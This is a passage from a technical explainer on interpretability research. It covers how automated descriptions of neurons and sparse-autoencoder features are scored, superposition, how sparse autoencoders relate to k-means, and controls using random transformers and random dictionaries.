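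Two scores that take less compute are based on yes-or-no questions. In detection, the language model reads the description and a passage and predicts whether the unit responds anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description. The answers are often combined into balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers on activating passages with the share on the others, so that guessing gives 50 per cent.

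Researchers now use these scores mostly for the features of sparse autoencoders, since computing them needs no human labour. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), describing and scoring 540 features cost about $50, $45 of it for scoring.

Many descriptions still rely on the strongest responses. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-5 agents work out a description together, starting from the ten passages with the strongest responses. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined 140 features whose activity distinguished good summaries from bad ones. A small language model had used the strongest examples to write their descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions of a great many features. Most of the 140 descriptions had little to do with quality, and the largest groups were about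 numbers (36 features) and computer code (21 features). The descriptions may well have been true of the strongest responses but missed what the features had in common on summaries. Drawing examples from a feature's whole range is better, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this practice typical.

Asking for one description per unit is also limiting, as the cupcake unit showed. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes that this approach struggles with units that have several unrelated meanings.

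### Descriptions that are too broad

A good score should fall when a description becomes too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scoring formulas do this. They started from the correct labels for a unit's concept and either deleted half of them at random, which imitates a narrow description, or added as many wrong ones, which imitates a broad one. Only five reliably gave a lower score in both cases: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, IoU and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. So Network Dissection's overlap formula, IoU, is sound, and the method's problems come from its fixed 0.5 per cent threshold and its list of concepts.

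Asking people whether a phrase fits a unit's strongest examples completely failed to detect overly broad descriptions. Adding extra labels never lowered a description's score, just as the top pictures could not rule out "animal" for the unit that responds to pets. The 57 interpretable units in AlexNet's first layer passed this kind of test, so some of their phrases may be too broad.

The simulation score uses correlation, which passed, but the usual way of choosing test passages can hide descriptions that are too broad. To save money, researchers often choose half of the passages from those with the strongest responses and half at random. Suppose a unit responds to dogs, which appear in 50 of 50,000 pictures, and someone describes it as "dogs or horses", with horses in another 50. Over the whole collection, this description is wrong on half of the pictures it picks out. But a test on 25 of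 the pictures with the strongest responses and 25 random ones has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of including a horse. If it includes none, "dogs or horses" scores exactly the same as "dogs".

Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed this on real units. Adding wrong labels noticeably lowered the correlation for 99.9 per cent of units when they sampled inputs evenly, but for only 60 per cent with the mixed sample. For units with a known function, they also measured how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 with even sampling and 0.66 with the mixed sample.

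Even sampling requires many tokens, because most features rarely activate. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. A small random sample will probably contain neither. The description "Socrates" then gets a perfect score on yes-or-no questions about whether the feature activates, as would any other description that predicts no activation in the sample.

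Another way to score a feature's description is to show a language model three passages, with low, medium and high responses for that feature, and ask it to use the description to put them in order. Random guessing gives the right order one time in six. One test used 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and one that swapped the medium and high responses. The ordering task gave the correct description the higher score for all 80. Predicting responses on a ten-step scale did so for 67, and yes-or-no scoring for at most 22.

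This is close to a range test, and current descriptions pass it only partly. Zhang and Wang applied it to features from more than 600 sparse autoencoders. The language model got the whole order right about 64 per cent of the time on most features, and 62 per cent of the time on the quarter of features that contributed most to total activity.

### How reliable the scores are

A score that responds to the right things can still vary too much to be useful for a single unit. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features several times, changing one step of the procedure at a time. They measured the proportion of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor. The table gives the results for features from a small language model, Pythia-160M.

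| Score | New random choice of examples | Reworded description |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | 0.86 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.24 |

When the examples changed, a feature's earlier simulation score did not predict its new one. The ten highest-scoring features from one draw of examples overlapped with the ten from another about as much as expected by chance. Averages over a few hundred features were more stable, with the mean detection score staying between 0.655 and 0.688 on four different collections of text. Claiming that one unit is interpretable because it scored 0.8 therefore requires repeating the scoring several times with different examples, while a claim about a layer's average is more reliable. Even averages have limits, because these choices affected the scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did.

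A high score may not depend on the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. The program that built the tests marked an average of 1.9 tokens in activating passages and 3.6 in the others. Within any one test, all the non-activating passages had the same number of marks. A rule that answers "no" whenever a passage has that number of marks, without using the description or the text, reaches a balanced accuracy of 96.9 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models that did the scoring.

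Those models did not necessarily count marks. When Chen removed the difference in marks, the rule's score fell to chance, but the score from one of the language models hardly changed. On ordinary passages without such clues, another model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real responses when it used the right descriptions and 0.01 when it used descriptions of other features. So the descriptions contain real information, but a score of 84 per cent does not show how much. Chen recommends reporting, next to every published score, the best score a rule can get without the description.

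Simulation scores can also be low in absolute terms. For 400 units in GPT-2 XL, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.16 with the real responses. Predicting each passage's true average response for every token in it would have given 0.29. The descriptions of these units were therefore less informative than the passage averages, which don't show which words activated a unit.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) returned to human labels for images and added a test of cause and effect. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of large vision networks and matched features to labels such as the pattern on a bird's belly. They also matched groups of up to three features, counting a group as active if any feature in it was active. These groups matched the labels better than the best single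 feature did. So in these systems, a concept often has no single detector, even when a few units together detect it fairly well.

They then used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as turning a plain belly striped, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. A feature that detects striped bellies should switch on after this change, but one that responds to a kind of background common in pictures of striped birds should not. In two of the four types of sparse autoencoder tested, the features' match with the labels and their response to the edited bird pictures rose and fell together as the dictionary grew. In the third type, the match mostly improved while the response stayed roughly level, and in the fourth, the match improved while the response fell sharply. A feature can therefore overlap well with a concept's labels, which is all that Network Dissection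 measures, and still fail to respond when the concept appears.

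## The same learner applied to a network's activations

Sparse autoencoders, which now supply most of the features that researchers name and score, belong to the same family as the one-layer learners of 2011. The main difference is that a sparse autoencoder takes activations as input instead of a patch of pixels. Activations are the numbers that a trained network computes at some point on the way to its output.

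### Why single neurons were not enough

Many of a trained network's neurons, the obvious units to describe, are hard to describe because they respond to unrelated inputs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

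A possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space and stores more features than the space has dimensions. A space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some of the feature directions must overlap. Reading the activations along one direction then also picks up other features, which is called interference (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

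Two neurons can store three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activations are the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. The last column shows the dot product of the activations with each direction, with negative values replaced by zero.

| Features present | Activations | Dot products | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
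| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When three features share two neurons in this way, a feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly, two that occur together are recovered at half strength, and all three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if features are rare, as most nameable things are. Neither neuron stands for a single feature, since the first changes with all three and the second with two of them. Someone who knew the three directions could still read the features, and a sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find such directions from the activations alone. This is the sparse coding problem again, with a dictionary larger than the input.

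Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a network could store its features in perpendicular directions, with no direction left unused, and still have polysemantic neurons if those directions were rotated away from the neurons' axes. Bricken and colleagues found that polysemantic neurons can also arise for another reason. They trained language models with only one active neuron at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

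Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and must predict the next word in four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires in one context, the model predicts that word with certainty and guesses among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right word, is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the neuron that mixes two contexts.

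### The equations

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use a standard form of the sparse autoencoder. For an activation vector $x$, the response of feature $i$ and the reconstruction are

$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

and training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

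The first equation is the encoder from the frog example, with a separate learned threshold for each unit. The loss is the sparse coding loss, with its L1 penalty. Multiplying each response by the length of $d_i$ replaces the limit on filter length.

Each feature has two vectors. The encoder weights $w_i$ determine when it responds, and the decoder direction $d_i$ is what it adds to the reconstruction. A feature's "direction" usually means $d_i$. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses the same vector for both, as did the early autoencoders for patches.

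The sparse autoencoder of 2011 used a penalty that pushed every unit towards the same average activity. The L1 penalty that replaced this one sets no such target, so features can detect concepts that differ widely in frequency, such as a common punctuation mark and a bridge mentioned once in a million words.

Bricken and colleagues didn't use full sparse coding to find the codes because they worried that it might be too powerful. It can extract features that the network itself cannot compute, since the network's layers do little more than compute weighted sums and cut off negative values. If a similarly simple encoder can detect a feature, the network could also detect it.

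The L1 penalty shrinks every response, including those of features that are present. Two popular variants avoid this by changing the function applied to the weighted sum. The table shows each function applied to the same four sums.

| Weighted sum plus $b_i$ | 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the standard form) | 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK, $K=1$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

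JumpReLU sets values up to its threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged, whereas a soft threshold of 1 would reduce 3 and 1.2 to 2 and 0.2. JumpReLU is usually trained with a penalty on the number of active features instead of their total strength. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and needs no sparsity penalty, because $K$ sets the number of active features. But it uses the same number of features for every input, whether the input is a blank page or a crowded street.

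### Side by side with the 2011 system

| | Coates and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Colour patch, 108 numbers | 512 neurons in a one-layer language model | Vector halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Dictionary | 1,600 filters | 4,096 features | About 1, 4 and 34 million features |
| Learner | K-means, among others | Sparse autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
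| Encoder | Triangle, a fixed formula | ReLU with learned weights | ReLU with learned weights |
| Active units | About half | A small fraction | Fewer than 300 on average |
| What is read off | Pooled sums, for a classifier | Single features | Single features |

The last row shows the biggest change in purpose. In 2011 the goal was a good classification score, and whether the units meant anything was secondary. Now researchers want the features themselves, so a dictionary that nobody can interpret is a failure, however well it reconstructs its input.

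Templeton and colleagues also use lighter preprocessing. They multiply all activations by a single number, which preserves the correlations between them, whereas k-means needed whitened patches to learn edges.

For image networks, the resemblance includes the sliding window. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, studies an image generator whose activations form a grid, with a long vector at every position. Baker calls these vectors patches, and a sparse autoencoder encodes each one separately, just as the older system encoded each 6-by-6 window.

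### Between k-means and principal components

*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that sparse autoencoders generalise k-means. K-means can be written as an autoencoder whose encoder gives 1 to the nearest centroid and 0 to the others, and whose decoder outputs the chosen centroid. The reconstruction error is exactly the k-means objective.

A sparse autoencoder relaxes this scheme by letting a feature's response vary with the input instead of always being 1, and by letting several features be active at once. The second change increases the number of regions into which the units divide the input space. Ten centroids give ten regions, while ten TopK features with $K=2$ give up to 45, one for each pair, and ten ReLU features give up to 1,024. Within each region, the reconstruction is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

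A TopK autoencoder with $K=1$, no bias terms, and the same unit-norm filters in its encoder and decoder is nearly identical to the gain-shape k-means of 2011. Both pick the best-matching filter and multiply it by its dot product with the input, but k-means also allows negative coefficients.

Budd and colleagues then found that the most accurate autoencoder, if allowed any linear rule in each region, clusters the data much as k-means does and runs a separate principal component analysis inside each cluster. The sparse autoencoder lies between plain k-means and this optimum. For example, suppose three points belong to one cluster, and the autoencoder has one feature available for that cluster and no constant in its decoder.

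| Point | K-means | Sparse autoencoder | Cluster with one principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (4, 2) | (2.77, 1.45) | (3, 1) |
| (4, 2) | (4, 2) | (3.96, 2.08) | (4, 2) |
| (5, 3) | (4, 2) | (5.16, 2.70) | (5, 3) |
| Total squared error | 4 | 0.38 | 0 |

K-means replaces every point in the cluster with the cluster's average. The autoencoder feature can place its reconstructions anywhere on a line through the origin, which passes close to the points. The principal component gives a line through the cluster's centre, and all three points in this example lie on that line, so it reconstructs them exactly. When Budd and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on 100 points in three clusters, the autoencoders' error also fell between those of the other two methods.

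In the most accurate method, the first coefficient measures one direction in the first cluster and an unrelated direction in the second, so no single description of that unit could fit everywhere. A sparse autoencoder's feature always adds the same direction, and Budd and colleagues describe the extra error as a trade-off for this consistency. A consistent direction makes a single description possible, but it does not guarantee that a person can find one.

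Like k-means, sparse autoencoders seem more likely to learn common patterns than rare ones. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally has to be before it contains a feature for that concept. A small dictionary may therefore have no feature for a rare landmark, just as k-means used centroids for slightly different edges instead of wheel hubs.

### The first reports on language models

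Bricken and colleagues worked with about the simplest language model that has the problem, a transformer (the design behind current language models) with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied the 4,096-feature dictionary most closely.

One of the researchers scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. He judged 412 ranges of activity from 162 features and neurons, on a scale where a score above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a score of 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis. The samples came evenly from the whole range of activity, so this was closer to a range test than most studies are. But the result rests on one person's judgement, and it leaves out the 460 of 4,096 features that were never or almost never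 active.

The best single example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25 per cent when the feature is barely active to 98 per cent when it is highly active. The feature misses some Arabic, including some instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature responds instead. The first feature's activity correlates at 0.74 with an automatic measure of how Arabic the text is. Only one of the network's neurons had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and that was a single example.

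Switching off the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The sparse autoencoder learns only from the activations, not from the model's predictions, so this effect is independent evidence that the model uses the feature. When Bricken and colleagues replaced all the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the layer kept 79 per cent of its contribution to the model's predictions, or 94.5 per cent with the largest dictionary.

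Cunningham and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with other ways of choosing directions in two slightly larger language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, by computing simulation scores for 150 features per method. In early layers, the sparse autoencoder's features scored far above neurons, random directions, principal components and independent components. But in layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the last layer the sparse autoencoder brought little improvement.

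The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five features of one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The test passages were a mix of the strongest examples and random ones, and Oikarinen and colleagues later found that this kind of sample fails to reveal when a description is too broad. The comparison between methods is probably more reliable than the scores, since all the methods were scored on the same test.

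Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Their largest dictionary had 34 million features. About 65 per cent of these were dead, meaning they did not respond to any of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million. The reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

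One feature responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature responds to mistakes in computer code. It is active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same typo in an English sentence, and it also responds to a division by zero. Forcing it on made the model produce an error message for correct code.

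Templeton and colleagues tested the Golden Gate feature and three others by having a language model rate how well about 1,000 passages that activated each feature fitted its description. Passages with strong responses nearly always fitted, and those with weak responses did so less often. This test measures precision. They say recall was harder to measure because they could not easily collect an unbiased sample of text about a concept. They chose the four features for their simplicity, so these features are not typical. They also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. For 82 per cent of the features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3, so most features did not simply duplicate a neuron.

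### Vision models

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the method to images again, using the activations of CLIP's image encoder rather than pixels. It also introduces a score for how focused a unit is. A separate image network measures the similarity of every pair of pictures in a large collection, and the unit's responses are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is the average similarity, with each pair weighted by the product of the unit's rescaled responses to the two pictures.

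In all five places tested, the best neuron scored 0.01. The best feature from a TopK variant scored between 0.57 and 0.73 with a dictionary no larger than the layer, and 1.00 with one 64 times as large. A nested version, in which the first few features must reconstruct the input reasonably well by themselves, did better with small dictionaries, scoring 0.84 in layer 11 compared with 0.61 for TopK.

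The gap is less dramatic than it looks. Suppose a neuron gives a rescaled response of 1 to each of 100 pictures of koalas and 0.4 to each of 49,900 other pictures. Pairs of koalas then carry less than 0.01% of the total weight, so the neuron scores near zero, about the same as a set of unrelated pictures. A feature that responded equally to the koalas and not at all to the rest would score high. The difference is real, because the neuron does fail the range test, but it could come entirely from the sparse autoencoder cutting off weak responses rather than finding a concept that the neuron lacked.

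The score of 1.00 is also the highest among many features, and a feature that responds to just two nearly identical photographs would reach it. Even so, when raters answered 1,000 questions by looking at the top pictures for two units and choosing the more focused set, their majority answer matched the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was 56 per cent for pairs with nearly equal scores and 94 per cent for pairs with the largest difference in scores.

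Some features that people can name are ones they did not expect. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained TopK autoencoders with 30,000 features on CLIP's final layer and measured how much each feature affected the match between a picture and a text. They found hundreds of surprising features, linked to words with two meanings, writing in the picture or quirks of the dataset. In a classifier for skin lesions, some influential features represented the background.

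### Where the abstraction comes from

A one-layer learner that finds edges when trained on pixels can, with little change, find Arabic script, famous bridges and programming errors when trained on a network's activations. The central question is how much of this abstraction comes from the learner and how much was already in the network.

The change of input matters. Budd and colleagues used the same TopK autoencoder design on pixels and on a language model's activations. On images of handwritten digits, it learned filters that look like edges and strokes, as the earlier learners would have, so the modern design does not produce abstract features by itself.

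The Golden Gate feature supports a stronger argument. It responds to photographs of the bridge and to the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about it in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. Yet the encoder computes only one weighted sum per feature and compares it with a threshold. Applied to pixels, such a unit could not keep detecting a face that moved sideways. It can recognise the bridge in six languages only if Claude 3 Sonnet has mapped these sentences to activations that share a direction. Templeton and colleagues trained the sparse autoencoder on text alone, so it cannot have learned to connect the photographs with the words, and the network must have done so.

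Depth seems to matter in the way we would expect from this argument. Templeton and colleagues describe the features of the earlier one-layer transformer as reflecting a very shallow knowledge of the world. A typical feature predicted biology nouns after the word "the" in a text about biology. However, the comparison with Sonnet doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the dictionaries and training data also differed.

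A feature's response is computed from the activation vector, so it cannot contain information the vector lacks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that years of work before sparse autoencoders had shown how much a linear classifier can predict from a language model's activations, including a word's part of speech and which noun a pronoun refers to. Those classifiers needed labels for a concept chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts from unlabeled activations.

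The learner's contribution is therefore its choice of directions. Neurons, principal components and sparse features can all represent the same activations, but in the early layers that Cunningham and colleagues tested, only some of these directions were easy to describe. Similarly, rotating AlexNet's units removed most of the detectors without removing any information.

How finely a concept is divided also depends on the learner. Base64 encodes computer data as letters and digits. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 text. With 4,096 they found three. One responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384 they found many more. The transformer was the same each time, so finding a single "base64 feature" is partly a result of the dictionary's size.

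The features also depend on the training text. Peng and colleagues list features for protests, cats and "how to" questions from sparse autoencoders trained on news headlines, and features for the national debt, postal reform and North Dakota from those trained on speeches in the US Congress. Some of these features could come from words that often occur together, a pattern that any reasonable representation of the text would preserve.

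Separating the network's contribution from the text's requires keeping the learner and the text the same while removing what the network has learned. Bricken and colleagues tried this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in the transformer. The sparse autoencoder still found many features, but the ones the researchers could interpret mostly responded to a single token, such as "file" or a full stop.

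## Controls with random networks and random dictionaries

If an autoencoder finds many describable features in a network with shuffled weights, a good description is weak evidence that the network learned anything. Likewise, if an autoencoder with a random dictionary scores well on a trained network, a high score is weak evidence that the autoencoder learned anything. The accuracy of randomly copied patches raised a similar doubt about the filters of 2011. Researchers have now run both controls on language models of a more realistic size.

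### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input).

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
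|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights |
| Randomised throughout | Random, but fixed for each token | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights |
| Before training | Initial values | Initial values |
| Noise control | A new random vector at every occurrence | Learned |

They trained TopK autoencoders on the activations of every version. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions, with 32 active at a time. They had a language model describe 100 features per autoencoder and scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test on marked tokens.

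In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the 70-million-parameter model, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, which agrees with the earlier result for a one-layer transformer. Reconstruction measures followed much the same pattern.

The noise control is the most informative of the five. It keeps all the trained weights but receives a different vector for the same word each time, and its features were almost impossible to describe. Features from the random networks, which were untrained but always received the same vector for a given word, scored well. In the largest model, the score therefore depended more on consistent input than on learned weights.

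The score also barely changed with the quality of the autoencoder. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues tried a dictionary only twice as large as the layer, with four active features. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard autoencoder, but the descriptions of its features scored about the same.

### How the structure of text survives

Random weights change the directions of features without necessarily mixing the features up. Suppose an activation vector is a sparse sum of feature directions, $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ records how strongly each feature is present. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

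$$Wx=(WD)z$$

The code $z$ is unchanged, so an autoencoder may be able to find the same features along the new directions $WD$. For example, the three features that shared two neurons in the previous section had the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A matrix with the rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.3, 1) moves these to (1, −0.3), (−0.07, 1.02) and (−0.94, −0.72). Inputs that contain a single feature still lie along three separate lines, but the angles between the lines are less even.

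Real layers are nonlinear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks with a nonlinear step. The outputs were still easy to reconstruct from a few active features. Even pure noise became easier to reconstruct this way after passing through a random network, so random networks may create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

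Text has a lot of sparse structure to preserve, because most words are rare. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to the word "papers". Another responded to "trainers" in sentences about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. A person could describe either feature correctly, perhaps over its whole range of responses. But the "trainers" feature groups its examples by spelling, regardless of meaning, which requires no learning in the network.

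The automatic descriptions don't always show when a feature responds to a particular string rather than a concept. In the model randomised throughout, a feature in layer 20 responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company. The language model that wrote the descriptions described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

To separate such features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activity in its strongest examples that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

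$$H=-\sum_t p_t\ln p_t$$

A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0. A feature with 60 per cent of its activity on "development" and 20 per cent each on "growth" and "authority" has an entropy of 0.95. In trained networks, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks, it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

Description scores and token entropy, taken together, show a difference between the trained and random networks that is not visible in the average description score. In the random networks, features that responded to a wider variety of tokens, and so had higher entropy, tended to have worse descriptions. The trained network also had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. One would expect such features from a network that has learned concepts, and Heap and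 colleagues do not claim that autoencoders miss them. However, high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, since the noise control had the highest entropy.

Features from a random network do much worse than features from a trained one when researchers can check them against known facts. Shi and colleagues describe such a test on a network trained on transcripts of chess games. Autoencoder features from the trained network scored 0.48 for how well single features identified properties of the board, while features from a random network scored 0.11. When the most precise features were used to reconstruct the position, the scores were 0.85 for the trained network and 0.01 for the random one.

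Even in chess, simple patterns in the transcript can predict some properties of the position. A linear classifier on the random network's activations scored 0.89 at predicting whether castling was still allowed, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the notation. Heap and colleagues suggest that this problem is more likely in language than in chess. A rare word usually goes with a particular meaning, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or have its own symbol in the transcript.

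### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the autoencoder random. Most of their results come from layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Each autoencoder had 73,728 features. The three controls restrict the features' encoder weights or decoder directions in different ways:

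- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights are random and never change, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

Korznikov and colleagues compared these with fully trained autoencoders on four kinds of score, including explained variance and auto-interpretability. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. Auto-interpretability is the detection score for 200 randomly chosen features. Each feature was tested on 100 passages, half of which activated it at varying strengths, so guessing gives 0.5.

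Sparse probing tests whether one feature, or a group of five, is enough to detect a concept such as positive sentiment. It selects the features whose average response differs most between examples with and without the concept, then trains a linear classifier on only those features. Random guessing scores 0.5.

Causal editing tests whether features can be used to change one fact without changing others. For example, a program replaces selected feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others. An edit that does nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so the baseline is again 0.5.

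The table gives results for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features, here at 160.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

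Korznikov and colleagues report that random baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for fully trained sparse autoencoders. They conclude that current scores are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They intend this as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

These headline figures come from different controls. The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to full training on interpretability, editing and reconstruction, while the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder. The fully frozen versions fall well short of full training on other scores. Their explained variance is at most about 0.6, even with the JumpReLU design, which suits them better. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's features score above 0.7 for interpretability, and the frozen decoder's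 editing score of 0.55 is barely above the score for doing nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues trained each version three times and made 30 statistical comparisons per score, across two designs and three layers. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for single-feature probing and 20 for editing, so it is too strong to say that the controls "match" it.

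The editing results depend heavily on the layer. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of the larger model Llama 3 8B, all versions, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The controls came close to the trained versions there because no version could edit facts cleanly. Shi and colleagues therefore treat layer 12 as the only informative layer for this comparison.

### What a turn of 37 degrees allows

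A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary direction has a chance of less than $10^{-315}$ of lying within this angle of any of the 73,728 starting directions. They infer that the soft-frozen autoencoder must work by combining directions that are still nearly random. But their calculation is about matching a target exactly, and a direction can be useful even when it is well short of an exact match.

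In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed target averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}=1/48$, or 0.021. The largest of 73,728 such cosines is on average at most $\sqrt{2\ln 73{,}728}=4.7$ standard deviations above zero. The nearest starting direction therefore has a cosine of about 0.10 with the target and is almost perpendicular to it.

Now turn a direction with cosine $c$ straight towards the target, stopping when its cosine with its own starting position has fallen to 0.8. Its cosine with the target is then

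$$0.8\,c+0.6\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

For $c=0.10$, this gives 0.08 + 0.60 = 0.68. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the choice of starting direction hardly matters. Even a starting direction perpendicular to the target would reach 0.6, which is 29 standard deviations above chance. The 37-degree limit rules out an exact match with nearly every concept but allows a fairly good approximation to any of them.

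Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the activations and everything else adds a vector of length 5 in a random direction. The dot product of the activations with any unit vector then contains noise of about 5/48, or 0.10. The concept contributes 1 to the dot product if the unit vector points exactly in the concept's direction. It contributes 0.10 for the nearest random direction, which is no larger than the noise, and 0.68 after that direction is turned toward the concept, which is more than six times the noise.

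The soft-frozen autoencoder has more freedom than this suggests, because training can turn its encoder weights by any amount. These weights determine when a feature responds, which is what an interpretability score measures. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant control for that score, and it did clearly worse. Even its features are not entirely random, because each responds to a random mixture of activations from a trained network.

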